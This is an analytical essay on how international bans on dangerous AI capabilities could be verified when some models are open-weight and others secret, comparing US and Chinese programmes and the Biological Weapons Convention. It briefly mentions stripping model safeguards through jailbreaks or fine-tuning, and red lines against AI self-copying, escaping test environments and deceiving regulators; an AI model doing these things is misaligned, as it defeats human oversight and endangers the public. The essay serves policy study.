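# Verifying AI bans when some models are published and others are secret: open-weight releases and closed state programmes in the United States and China

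## What is being banned, and what each kind of access lets an outsider test

An international ban on an AI capability would forbid governments and companies from building or keeping AI models that can perform a specified dangerous task, such as designing a biological weapon or breaking into a power grid. Scientists, campaigners and the United Nations' human rights chief have all called for roughly this kind of prohibition, usually under the name "red lines". States that sign such a ban will want verification, which means gathering evidence that the other parties are complying. How much evidence they can get depends heavily on where the model is kept. Some developers publish their models for anyone to download. Others keep them on their own machines and either let the public use them through a website or give outsiders no access.

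Suppose two models are at opposite extremes of access. A company has put one on a public website for anyone to download, and an army keeps the other on a classified network and has never confirmed that it exists. A foreign government suspects that either model could attack critical infrastructure without human direction, by breaking into a utility's network, taking over the control equipment and shutting it down. The government's engineers can test the downloadable model by copying the files to their own computers, building a replica of a utility's network, directing the model to attack it and counting how often the power goes off. If the model refuses, they can retrain it until it complies. They need nobody's permission, and engineers in other countries can repeat the test on the same files. They can do none of this with the army's model. They can only read budgets, study satellite pictures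 of data centres, talk to defectors and ask the army's government about it.

### Three kinds of ban

How much that difference matters depends on what the rule forbids. A capability ban forbids building or holding a model that can do a specified thing, whether or not it ever does it. A behaviour ban forbids a system from acting in a specified way. A use ban forbids people from using AI for a specified purpose.

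If the suspicion about both models is correct, a capability ban on unaided infrastructure attacks puts the company and the army in breach even while their models are not running. A behaviour ban is breached when a running system carries out an attack. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a guest post on the OECD's AI policy site, sets a demanding standard for this kind of ban, requiring a design that keeps the system from crossing the line even when a user orders it to. A use ban restricts only what people do with the capability. A criminal who downloads the public model and uses it to attack a water plant breaks the ban, and so does a general who uses the classified model against a foreign power grid.

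Attacks leave evidence that may let investigators work out what happened without seeing the model involved. A utility that loses power, for example, has logs, damaged equipment and good reason to call investigators in. This is less true of uses that a government can hide at home, such as surveillance. An ability that nobody has used leaves no such evidence, so somebody has to examine the model to find it or to show that it is absent. A capability ban therefore depends on access to the model more than the other two bans do.

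### Who has proposed red lines, and whether any is in force

The published proposals mix all three kinds of ban. In March 2024 the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings of leading scientists from China and elsewhere, produced the *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) in Beijing. The newsletter AI Safety in China counted 24 signatories, among them the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao and the former Chinese vice foreign minister Fu Ying. The statement's line on cyberattacks is a capability ban, under which no AI system "should be able to autonomously execute cyberattacks" that cause serious financial loss or equivalent harm. Its line on power seeking is a behaviour ban, because it concerns a system's actions. The remaining lines cover self-copying or self-improvement without human approval, help with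 weapons of mass destruction, and the deception of designers or regulators about any of the above.

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025) is a campaign managed by the French Center for AI Safety and the think tank The Future Society. It opened at the UN General Assembly in September 2025 and asks governments to reach an agreement by the end of 2026. More than 300 prominent signatories and 90 organisations support it, including the Chinese developer Z.ai and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. The campaigners sort red lines into only uses and behaviours, but they explain behaviours as what AI systems "can do", which describes capabilities. One of their examples would prohibit "the uncontrolled release of cyberoffensive agents capable of disrupting critical infrastructure".

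The campaigners say they endorse no particular red line, so that example is not proposed treaty text, but it shows how much a ban's scope can depend on its verb. The rule would cover a company that publishes such an agent, but an army that keeps its agent on a classified network could argue that it has released nothing and is therefore exempt. The army would still be in breach under the Beijing wording. A ban's wording can therefore favour secrecy, regardless of how hard compliance is to test.

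Later lists have kept the infrastructure example near the top. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks Athens 2025 Report* (2026) lists offensive cyber capabilities and the autonomous control of critical infrastructure as two of its seven domains. The participants did not fully agree on the specific lines. At the 2026 IDAIS meeting in London, signatories warned that people with minimal technical capacity would gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026).

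None of these proposals binds any state. Existing international rules mostly concern uses, and many are voluntary or regional. The European Union's AI Act bans certain applications inside the Union. UNESCO's 193 member states adopted a recommendation against social scoring and mass surveillance. The United States and China agreed in 2024 that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. AI companies' own safety policies come closest to putting rules about capability into practice.

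Diplomacy moved slowly in the autumn of 2026. In September, Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, called for agreed red lines (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*). Washington and Beijing agreed the same month to set up a channel for AI incidents, but Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future" in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. On 21 November, 128 states agreed only to work towards rules on autonomous weapons by 2028. *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (The News International, 2026) reports that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed any binding commitment. On 23 November, Secretary-General António Guterres urged states to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year (Xinhua, 2026, *Guterres calls for multilateral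 framework to manage AI risks worldwide*).

### What a model consists of

These models consist of a very long list of numbers and a comparatively short program that uses them. During training, the developer feeds the program large amounts of text and other data, and an automatic procedure gradually adjusts the numbers until the output is close to what the developer wants. The finished numbers, called weights, and the program are enough to run the model. An ability such as attacking a power grid is spread across the numbers rather than stored in any one of them, so testers mostly discover it by running the model and observing what it does.

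Fine-tuning changes a model's weights by training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. It costs very little compared with the original training. A company might fine-tune a general model to answer questions about its products, and an army might fine-tune the same model on records of network intrusions.

Safeguards are the measures that keep a model from giving dangerous help. Developers build some of them into the weights by fine-tuning the model to decline certain requests. Others are separate filter programs that check a user's message on the way in and the model's reply on the way out. An interface is a chat page, or a connection for other software, through which a user sends requests to a model running on the developer's computers. The user sees only what the developer's system sends back.

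An open-weight release removes that separation. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, point out that a developer cannot recall weights once they are public, and that anyone who holds them can bypass the safeguards through clever phrasing (a "jailbreak") or fine-tuning. Users sometimes also weaken safeguards by accident when they fine-tune for an innocent purpose.

Safeguards change what a model does but may not change what it can do. An inspector enforcing a behaviour ban therefore needs to test the safeguards as well as the model. Under a capability ban, the inspector needs to get past them, because the army that owns the model can switch off its own filters at any time. This requires elicitation, which means using prompting, tools or further training to bring out the most a model can do. How far elicitation can go depends on the inspector's access.

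### The ladder of access

Outsiders cannot test a model they have no access to, such as the army's. Evidence from spending, hardware or leaks may show that a programme exists, but it is a poor guide to how well the resulting model could attack a power grid.

A public interface gives what specialists call black-box access, which means the tester can only send inputs to a model and read its outputs. The tester can give the model a standard set of problems, try jailbreaks by hand, reuse attacks that worked on another model, or have a program search for phrasings that succeed. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue that every auditor should get at least this much access. It costs little, exposes no trade secrets, and produces results that clearly belong to the system under test. Their main case study is a New York City law that requires bias audits of automated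 hiring tools. Those audits examine how a tool treats applicants, whereas a capability ban concerns what a model could do if its owner wanted it to. A model that takes down the replica grid has the ability, but if it declines, the tester can't tell whether it lacks the ability or whether the safeguards are hiding it.

A developer can clear up much of that ambiguity by offering an interface without filters and, ideally, a version of the model that was never trained to refuse requests. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) does not list this as a separate level of access, but it describes the problem this addresses, which is that nobody can study the filters apart from the model through an ordinary interface. The tester can then give the model hacking tools and a replica network and measure its skill fairly directly. The tester still can't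 retrain the model and has to trust that it is the one the developer really holds.

Possession of the weights, or white-box access, removes both limits for the particular model in hand. Casper and colleagues list what it adds. Testers can calculate which changes to an input will push the model towards a forbidden answer, where before they had to guess. They can examine the activity inside the model as it works. They can also fine-tune it, which may bring out abilities that ordinary prompting leaves dormant. Fine-tuning probably matters most for a capability ban, because a serious attacker would do it too. (A failed attempt still proves less than a successful one, however good the access.)

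Outsiders can test a model this deeply even if its weights are not published. Casper and colleagues also describe "de facto white-box" access, which lets auditors run any procedure they like on a model, including fine-tuning, but not copy the weights. A company could offer this through a special interface or in a guarded room. An army could in principle do the same, so if outsiders can't test its model, that is because the army chooses not to let them.

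With the fullest access, the tester has the weights and the training records: the data, the code, notes on method and the developer's own test results. The tester can then look for attack material in the training data, check whether test problems leaked into it and inflated the scores, and aim new tests at weaknesses the developer has already found. Most open-weight releases don't provide this much access, since developers usually withhold the data and often the full code. Records are a separate kind of access and could come without weights; for example, an inspector might read an army's training logs without having access to the model.

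The value of a given level of access also depends on who bears the burden of proof. Cen and Alur treat an audit as a statistical test that starts from a presumption, with the burden on whoever wants to overturn it. If a treaty presumes compliance, testers can catch the company that published its model but will never catch the army. If it presumes a breach until the developer shows otherwise, the army fails by default. The IDAIS signatories want the burden on developers. But the guest post on the OECD's site concedes that many developers of current language models probably could not prove that their systems will stay within a red line, so the open company might fail as well.

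### Open models, private programmes, open societies

Whether a model is downloadable or secret, whether the programme behind it is state-directed or private, and whether it comes from a free country or a dictatorship are three separate questions. A model is open if anyone can download its weights. A programme is state-directed if a government runs, commissions or controls it, and private if a company pursues it for its own ends. A society is open if its press, courts and legislature can find out what governments and companies are doing and challenge it.

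Companies can publish model weights even in a society that is not open. Özcan and colleagues recount that OpenAI and DeepSeek announced models with comparable software skills early in 2025. OpenAI, an American company, kept its weights secret, while DeepSeek, a Chinese company, published them. In 2026, most of the leading downloadable models are Chinese.

Governments also use open-weight models. Özcan and colleagues cite an allegation that Meta's were used for Chinese military purposes, in breach of Meta's licence. If the allegation is true, the army's secret model in the example might well be a fine-tuned copy of a public one. Tests of the public version would then show what the army started from, but not what it had added.

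Private firms in open societies also do military work. The American developer Anthropic had a $200 million contract with the US Department of War, and in early 2026 it refused to lift its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, according to the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*. The dispute became public, and more than 1,000 people who worked at Google and OpenAI called on their employers, in an open letter, to keep the same limits. Such publicity is a check on a government, but it does not let outsiders test a model.

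Four positions compete over what all this implies for a ban:

- Bans would burden open developers and open societies more than secretive ones, because outsiders can catch the former in a breach and can't test the latter.
- Enforcement should start with openly released models anyway, because inspectors can test them now and need no one's consent.
- Openly released models warrant stricter scrutiny than closed ones, because nobody can recall them and any user can strip out their safeguards.
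- Inspectors should look at developers and computing hardware instead of published models, because a secret programme needs staff and machines just as an open one does.

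## The case that bans would burden open developers and open societies more

Critics argue that although a capability ban would formally apply to all developers equally, some could ignore it because inspectors would be unable to catch them.

A government can punish a breach only after somebody has found it. Outsiders can search a company's published weights for the banned ability, but not the weights on an army's classified network. The company will therefore probably be punished for a breach, while the army probably won't. The army knows this, so it has less reason to obey, and in practice the same ban restricts the company more.

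Specialists in verification accept much of this reasoning. Harack, Trager and colleagues argue in *Verification for International AI Governance* that an agreement will probably do little to change what states do if nobody can detect violations. They say other states can confirm that a model has been published without any verification regime, although finding out what it can do still takes testing. They also think robust agreements against making cyberweapons are infeasible, because states can develop and stockpile them in secret. An army's model for attacking power grids would be such a weapon.

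### Who holds the view

Few writers combine all these steps. Microsoft's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), signed by Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI, Google and many other firms, argues that closed models can "fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect" and warns that premature restrictions on open models could drive innovation overseas. Both points are part of this case, but the letter uses them to defend open release in general and doesn't discuss treaties. OpenAI and Google keep their own leading models closed, so the letter isn't just open developers defending their own interests.

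Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, comes a little closer in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, where he urges great caution about restricting capabilities, "especially if other nations pursue less restrictive paths". According to Michael West Media's *Meta wants lower AI barriers as it launches new model*, he has also complained that American labs face many additional restrictions on training data, which gives foreign developers of open models an advantage. That complaint is about unequal rules, but the argument from detection is more troubling for a treaty because it applies even when the rules are equal.

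Academic defenders of open models expect licensing rules and liability for downstream harm to damage open developers disproportionately (Bommasani, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023, *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models*). A company can't supervise what strangers do with weights they have downloaded, so liability for the results would burden it heavily regardless of how well the regulator detected breaches.

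Security analysts Dodge and Hochberg (2026) make the bluntest version of this case in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*. They argue that China's leaders favour AI arms control because they intend to cheat and expect the United States to comply. In their view, the rule of law backs treaties in America and allied countries, whereas the Chinese Communist Party would ensure that nobody in China complied. They add that China is behind in AI models and hardware, so it gains from anything that slows everyone else down. They propose restricting rivals' access to the technology without seeking the rivals' agreement. Their evidence for Beijing's intentions is indirect. It consists of China's record on trade agreements and the behaviour of interwar Germany and the Soviet Union. Their argument is also about kinds of government, and does not depend on whether anyone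 publishes models.

### A small model of detection and penalty

A little arithmetic shows what the position depends on. The numbers here are invented for illustration. Let b be what a banned capability is worth to its developer, p the chance that somebody detects it, and F the penalty that follows detection. A developer that considers only its own advantage keeps the capability when

b > p × F.

Suppose that b is 2 and F is 10 for everyone. An open developer with a p of 0.9 faces an expected penalty of 9, so it gives the capability up. A closed developer with a p of 0.1 faces an expected penalty of 1, so it keeps the capability. The open developer loses the full 2, while the closed developer loses only 1 in expected penalties. Although the two started level, the ban leaves the closed developer with a capability that the open one lacks.

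The tipping point is p = 0.2, which is b divided by F. A company that keeps its weights private but offers a public chat page could fall on either side, depending on how much testers can learn through the page. An open developer could also lower its p by no longer publishing.

The result holds only if F is the same for the open and closed developers. A treaty could punish concealment more heavily, and at a p of 0.1 any penalty above 20 would deter the closed developer. But a penalty that large is hard to impose on a major military power. If the treaty instead raised F to 20 for everyone, an open developer that had overlooked a banned ability in its own model would face an expected penalty of 18.

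The calculation also assumes that b is the same for both. Dropping that assumption probably strengthens the complaint, because an army that alone can shut down a rival's power grid probably values that ability more than a company values one it is about to give to everyone, including competitors. If the capability is worth 5 to the army, F has to exceed 50 before the army gives it up.

The assumption that punishment follows detection is shakier. If governments find a breach and do nothing, F is zero and openness makes no difference to anyone's incentives. Dodge and Hochberg give the example of the Treaty of Versailles, where the other parties knew that Germany was violating the treaty but lacked the political will to enforce it.

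The calculation also changes over several years. If the chance of exposure is 0.1 each year, the chance of exposure at some point in ten years is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent. The expected penalty over the decade is then about 6.5, which is enough to deter a developer for whom the capability is worth 2 in total. It isn't enough if the capability is worth 2 every year, because the expected penalty each year is only 1.

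Finally, the model assumes that everyone cheats when it pays. Harack and colleagues plan for such a party, which they call a "covert adversary". But some developers will obey a rule simply because it is the rule. A closed developer that does this gives up the same 2 as an open one, so the unequal burden comes from secrecy combined with a willingness to cheat.

### From open developers to open societies

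The same formula applies to two armies that both keep their weights secret. In one country, legislators vote on the army's budget and question its officials. Reporters cultivate sources inside the programme, and courts can order the release of documents or protect an employee who reports a breach. Publicly traded contractors must tell investors about important contracts and risks, though how much they must reveal about AI depends on each country's disclosure rules. In the other country, the ruling party controls the press, the courts and the legislature. Suppose these institutions raise p to 0.3 in the first country while it stays at 0.1 in the second. The first army then faces an expected penalty of 3 and gives up a capability worth 2, while the second faces an expected penalty of 1 and keeps the same capability.

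An open society may also make punishment more certain. If a treaty has force in domestic law, a court can act against a firm or a ministry without waiting for foreign governments to be willing to act. Dodge and Hochberg rely on this point more than on detection. They write that during past agreements America's own institutions "precluded any form of cheating".

That is probably too strong. A democracy can keep a classified programme hidden for years, and secrecy laws deter many people who might otherwise talk. Even the public quarrel between Anthropic and the US Department of War did not show outsiders what any classified model could do. But the argument requires only that p differ between the two countries, and it would be surprising if a free press and an independent legislature made no difference to it.

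The arguments about open developers and open societies differ on who would bear the burden of a ban. Chinese companies publish most of the leading downloadable models, so they would bear much of the burden if developers are exposed by publishing their weights. American companies and agencies would bear much of it if the exposure comes from courts and newspapers instead. The objection that a ban would favour China therefore has to rest on the argument about societies, since the one about open weights gives it little support.

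### The Biological Weapons Convention

The main precedent for that argument is the treaty that outlawed biological weapons. On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon ended the American offensive biological weapons programme. At about the same time, the Soviet leadership decided to start a large new programme based on genetic engineering. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) reports that Nixon's decision was widely publicised and that most of the documents explaining it are open to readers in archives and his presidential library. It describes the Soviet decision as highly secret, with all the contemporary documents on the offensive programme still classified more than four decades later.

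The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature on 10 April 1972 and came into force on 26 March 1975, according to *Biological Weapons Convention*. Like a capability ban, it applies even to weapons that nobody has used.

It had no inspectors. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* notes that the parties rely on sharing information voluntarily and consulting one another about suspected breaches.

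The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and set up Biopreparat a year later. The Federation of American Scientists' page *Biopreparat* describes it as a civilian pharmaceutical and vaccine company that served as cover for weapons work at some forty sites. The cover was partly true, because about half the staff worked on cures and antidotes. In *Biohazard*, his memoir of helping to run the organisation, Alibek recalls that the ministries of defence, agriculture and health, the Academy of Sciences and the KGB all took part in the programme.

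The programme stayed secret until 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected to Britain. He described a network of laboratories where several thousand scientists and technicians worked on diseases such as anthrax, plague and smallpox. According to the Guardian (2001), his account led President George Bush and the British prime ministers Margaret Thatcher and John Major to challenge the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev. In 1991 Soviet officials let an American and British team tour four of the main sites. The visitors found cleaned-up laboratories and met with denials. "These people just sat there and lied to us," one British inspector later told the writer Richard Preston, in an interview quoted in CounterVortex's *Biopreparat*.

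Alibek, Biopreparat's former first deputy director, defected to the United States in 1992. Chas (2022) credits him and Pasechnik with revealing the full extent of the programme, including the mass production of smallpox as a weapon. Also in 1992, Russian President Boris Yeltsin publicly admitted that the Soviet programme had violated the convention. Zilinskas records that officials under Vladimir Putin have since gone back to denying it.

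Seventeen years passed between the signing of the convention and Pasechnik's defection, so the chance of detection, p, was evidently low. The penalty, F, was low too. The known response to his disclosures was diplomatic pressure, and Yeltsin's admission came only after the Soviet state had collapsed. Even insiders had only a partial view because, according to Zilinskas, Biopreparat's managers lacked the clearances to learn about decisions at the top.

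Member states later spent about six years negotiating an inspection protocol for the convention, which would have required governments to declare relevant facilities and accept visits to them. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001. American officials argued that it would not catch a determined cheat and would endanger national security and American companies' confidential business information.

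Part of that objection is sound, because offensive and defensive work in biology look so alike that inspectors would have to gather information on the civilian biotechnology industry, possibly including trade secrets. Harack and colleagues give this as one of the main reasons the convention still has no formal verification. The American government was in effect arguing that inspection itself would impose unequal burdens, since honest companies would open their laboratories while a state with another Biopreparat would clean up before the inspectors arrived.

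### Where the precedent fits AI

AI closely resembles biological weapons in some respects. A model that finds flaws in software can help a utility repair its network or help an army attack it, much as one laboratory can make vaccines or weapons. A civilian company could provide cover for a military AI programme, as Biopreparat did for germ warfare. If a treaty provides no access to closed models, other governments will again depend heavily on insiders who decide to talk.

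But the United States gave up little by joining the convention. Nixon had already renounced the weapons, and he apparently thought they had little value to a country with nuclear arms. ("We'll never use the damn germs," he is supposed to have said.) Harack and colleagues suggest that the great powers accepted a treaty without verification partly because they doubted that secret violations would seriously threaten them. Although the Soviet Union cheated and the United States did not, the case is therefore poor evidence that compliance put the open side at a serious disadvantage. Governments expect much more from advanced AI, so the disadvantage of complying with an AI ban could be larger. They might also refuse to sign one, as they did for decades with chemical weapons until negotiators had dealt with verification.

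American openness in 1969 was a matter of speeches, archives and politics. The US government did not make its anthrax strains freely available, which would have been the nearest equivalent of publishing a model's weights. The history of Biopreparat therefore supports the argument about open societies but offers very little evidence about open developers.

AI programmes also leave different physical evidence from biological weapons programmes. When Harack and colleagues wrote, training the largest models took tens of thousands of advanced chips and hundreds of millions of dollars. A project of that size is probably harder to disguise than a weapons line inside a vaccine plant. But modifying an existing open model can cost only thousands of dollars on widely available hardware. An army that fine-tuned a downloaded model for attacks on power grids might leave less evidence than Biopreparat did.

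A defector from a secret AI programme could be more useful than Pasechnik, though. Pasechnik brought mainly his testimony, which Soviet officials could deny. An engineer who left with a copy of the weights would give foreign governments something they could test themselves.

### What exposure is worth to those who comply

The argument so far treats exposure only as a burden, and this is where it is most open to criticism, because a developer that others can inspect can also show them that it is obeying the rule. Harack and colleagues list demonstrating compliance among the main purposes of verification, alongside detecting and deterring breaches.

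They explain its value through the prisoner's dilemma, in which two parties would both do better by cooperating, but each is tempted to cheat. Parties that deal with each other repeatedly can sustain cooperation if each can see whether the other has cheated and can respond. Each then has a reason to make its own conduct easy to check, because the other's restraint depends on being able to check it. An article in Lawfare applies similar reasoning to companies, which need robust evidence of compliance so that none can gain an edge by secretly breaking safety rules.

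To include this in the earlier model, let v be what a developer gains when others believe that it complies, perhaps because a rival holds back in return or because foreign customers trust its products. If v is 3, an open developer that gives up a capability worth 2 gains 1 overall. A closed developer that gives up the same capability but can't prove it loses 2 and gains nothing. With these numbers, which are also invented, an honest developer that works in secret does worst. It could improve its position by letting inspectors in, as states have done with civilian nuclear material.

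The size of v depends on whether anyone rewards the proof. Dodge and Hochberg would expect a hostile government to treat evidence of American compliance as useful intelligence about what America lacks. They argue that under past treaties, the party that cheated learned more about the regulated weapons than the party that complied. Nixon's very public renunciation of germ weapons gives them some support, since it did not stop the Soviet leadership from expanding its own programme. It is not a clean test, because the renunciation came without inspections and Moscow could not independently confirm it.

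An open developer can also prove only so much by publishing. Harack and colleagues point out that a state can show it has an AI capability by demonstrating it, but may need a great deal of evidence to show it lacks one. Even if testers around the world searched a company's published model and found nothing, the company might have a more dangerous model it never released. To answer that suspicion, it would have to let inspectors see its unpublished work, as a closed developer would.

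## The case for starting with openly released models

Kristy Loke, who studies China's AI policy, and the computer scientist Stephen Casper see the ease of checking open models as an opportunity. Writing in The Wire China in June 2026, they propose that the United States and China begin cooperating on AI safety with open-weight models, because rivals who distrust each other can still agree on things that both can check. Researchers anywhere can download published weights and test whether a model meets a standard. Neither government has to take the other's word, or build special infrastructure for inspecting a closed model. (Casper was also lead author of the paper on black-box access.)

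The critics of bans conclude from the same difference in access that a ban would be unfair. Loke and Casper ask what two hostile governments could agree on now, and don't discuss fairness between open and closed developers.

Openly released models are harder to test in some places than in others. Running the most capable ones at full capacity can require hardware costing millions of dollars, according to *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026). *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites estimates that the United States has about three-quarters of the world's performance in large AI computing clusters and China about 15 per cent. The two governments can therefore test each other's published models easily, but a laboratory in a poorer country might have to rent machines from one of them.

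### The interests the two governments share

Loke and Casper argue that both governments want open models to flourish. The Trump administration endorsed them in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, and open-source AI has long been part of China's industrial strategy. Cheung and Wang (2026) explain in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* that openness suits Beijing because China has much less computing power than the United States, so it gains when developers elsewhere improve its models, and because Chinese chipmakers can tune their hardware to published weights.

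This claim has looked weaker since June. *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, reports that China's Commerce Ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai in July to discuss limiting overseas access to their best models, possibly by barring public release. In October the ministry proposed export controls on the weights of leading models. The draft exempts open-source technology already in the public domain and offers easier licensing for other open-source exports, according to the Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*. Meanwhile, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent floated sanctions against Chinese AI companies. Each government probably prefers its own country's open models to the other's.

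The two governments also share an interest in avoiding a disaster. Loke and Casper expect that a serious incident involving an open model would cause a public backlash in both countries and endanger open release altogether. They call this a "Chernobyl Moment". Webster adds that Beijing has its own reason to avoid one, because the world might blame China for a cyber catastrophe caused by a Chinese model, as many people blamed it for the Covid pandemic.

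Neither government can manage this risk alone, because open models cross borders easily. China blocks Hugging Face, the main Western site for distributing models, yet Loke and Casper report that 41 per cent of the models people download from it come from Chinese companies. If the US government stopped American companies from publishing dangerous models, Americans would still be exposed to Chinese ones.

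Both countries already test open models. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government-affiliated institute, assessed 15 Chinese coding models for misuse and other risks. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has tested DeepSeek's models, which it could do without Beijing's permission.

The testers have tended to look for different things, though. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), which Loke co-wrote, compared 30 Chinese and 14 American documents collected in April 2024 and found moderate agreement on the need for evaluations and adversarial testing. But American officials wanted to know whether a model would make it easier to build a weapon, whereas CAICT listed hazardous chemicals as a type of forbidden content, alongside gambling and pornography. The gap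 may be closing. AI Safety in China has since reported that CAICT expanded its benchmark to include frontier risks.

### From a working group to red lines

Loke and Casper propose starting with a bilateral technical working group rather than a treaty. Policy and technical experts, advised by leading developers in each country, would meet regularly to compare concerns and best practices. If that went well, the group could develop shared standards for high-risk open models and help resolve misunderstandings. It could also lay the groundwork for red lines on both open and closed models.

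Suppose the group agrees on a replica of a utility's network and a way of scoring attacks on it. Each government runs the test on the other's new releases and brings any surprising result to the group. After several rounds, both might trust the test, and they could then base a capability ban on it. Applying that ban to closed models would still require access to them, which years of success with open models wouldn't provide.

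Other writers support parts of this plan. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, also proposes a regular joint technical working group, though it would deal with frontier systems in general, not only openly released models. Xiao Qian is deputy director of a security centre at Tsinghua University, so the idea has at least one well-placed Chinese supporter. Castro (2025), in *China, US can compete and cooperate on AI*, argues that the two countries can share the science of stress-testing models without sharing rules.

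Some Chinese legal scholars want more substantive measures than a working group. Cheung and Wang describe Huang Li's proposal for a "negative list", which would bar developers from publishing weights that could help someone make chemical or biological weapons or find vulnerabilities in computer systems. China's October draft has a similar provision, which, according to Colville's *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*, would prohibit the export of AI that is very good at carrying out cyberattacks, escaping from test environments or copying itself. Cyberattack and self-copying also appear in the red lines that scientists agreed on in Beijing in 2024. Both Chinese proposals restrict only how a model spreads, so a company could comply and still keep the model.

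The nearest American counter-view is MacCarthy and Schonander's *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026), which appeared a month after Loke and Casper's article and doesn't mention it. MacCarthy and Schonander agree that the security of open models is a good subject for technical exchange, since nobody knows how to keep safeguards on a model that users can modify. But they would put off red lines until the two sides had built some trust, and they warn Washington against pressing China to restrict open release. Nearly all of China's models are open, so Beijing would see that pressure as an attempt to hold back its industry. This is a serious difficulty for Loke and Casper, because a standard for high-risk open models has to specify what happens when a model fails, and the obvious answer, that its developer shouldn't publish it, is a restriction on open release.

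Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, proposes a different modest start, "AI safety in parallel". Each country would reduce risks for its own reasons and share some testing methods, and neither's promises would depend on what the other does. If binding agreements are as unlikely as he thinks, there is little to verify, and the main advantage of open models matters less. He also warns that learning how to test for a dangerous capability can come close to learning how to build it. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) adds a related concern that the United States could lose a lead of some months through technical exchanges.

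The United States and China have since moved towards an exchange like this. They agreed in September 2026 to hold a regular dialogue, and Bessent said in November that it would cover best practices for testing advanced models, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*.

### How a developer gains from being easy to check

Publishing a model gives its developer a defence against false accusations. Suppose an American agency announces that a Chinese company's open model shut down a replica power grid in 30 of 100 attempts, and the company denies it. A university in a third country can download the same model, compare checksums to confirm it has the right files, and repeat the test. Checksums are short codes computed from a file's contents that change if anyone alters the file.

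If the university sees only 2 successes in 100 attempts under the same conditions, the agency's figure is almost certainly wrong. If the attempts are independent, a model with a true success rate of 30 per cent would do that badly in fewer than one in a trillion sets of 100 attempts. (The numbers are invented.) A closed developer cannot defend itself this way. It can publish its own results or invite auditors, but its accuser can reply that the tested model was a different version.

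This works only if the accuser discloses its method, and it may have good reasons not to. Instructions for getting a model to attack a power grid would be useful to criminals. The agency might also say that it fine-tuned the model on classified data. Through the proposed working group, the two governments could exchange methods privately and agree to disregard any finding that the other side can't reproduce.

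Proving compliance is harder than refuting a particular accusation, because the developer has to show that its model lacks an ability. *Beyond Open vs. Closed* (Bateman, Baer and colleagues, 2024) notes that experts can't yet analyse AI models as fully as ordinary software, even with the weights and extensive documentation. Still, if independent testers repeatedly fail to find the ability, that is better evidence of compliance than a closed developer's promise.

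There is some evidence that openness earns trust. Li Zixuan, a product director at Z.ai, has said that a Chinese company must publish its models to enter the American market because "people just don't accept your API" (access through the company's own interface). Cheung and Wang, who report the remark, also cite Chinese scholars who worry about depending on foreign closed models, whose owners could cut off service at any time. These customers care about control of their data and systems, so we can't infer from their behaviour how much a government would concede in return for proof that a rival is obeying a ban.

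### Models behind the frontier

One objection is that this approach starts with the wrong models. Loke and Casper themselves say that open models have consistently been a few months behind the best closed ones. When they wrote, the model causing the most alarm was Claude Mythos, which had found previously unknown software vulnerabilities. Anthropic had declined to release it publicly.

A capability ban sets a fixed limit, which an open model can exceed even if it trails the best models. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) describes security researchers' concern that GLM-5.2, an open model from Z.ai, makes advanced hacking cheaper and more accessible. The lag may even help. Webster reports that Chinese experts expect American developers to encounter new dangers first, which would give Beijing time to block a release. Testers would also know what to look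 for.

This reply works well if the aim is to keep dangerous tools away from criminals, but not if the aim is to stop armies from having them. Bessent described the purpose of the talks in the first way in May, when he spoke of making sure that "nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models".

The first stage would also fall mainly on Chinese companies, which publish most of the leading open models. It would cover some American companies too, since OpenAI and Google publish smaller models. But Beijing could reasonably ask when the best American models would be covered, and Loke and Casper give no date.

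### Whether it rewards concealment

A developer that expects its model to fail the test could stop publishing. Gomes argues that restrictions on open models, without a supervised alternative, push activity into places with less oversight. He cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips in 2024 and 2025, and a survey in which 69 per cent of organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited AI tools. These examples show that buyers and users evade restrictions, but they are weaker evidence about whether a developer would hide a model it could no longer publish.

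Loke and Casper's first stage gives developers little reason to hide, because its working group only compares results and imposes no penalty. Open release also brings customers and attention that a developer would lose by closing its models. In the earlier example, a closed developer that keeps a banned capability worth 2 and faces an expected penalty of 1 has a net gain of 1. An open developer that gives up the capability does better if openness is worth more than 1 to it.

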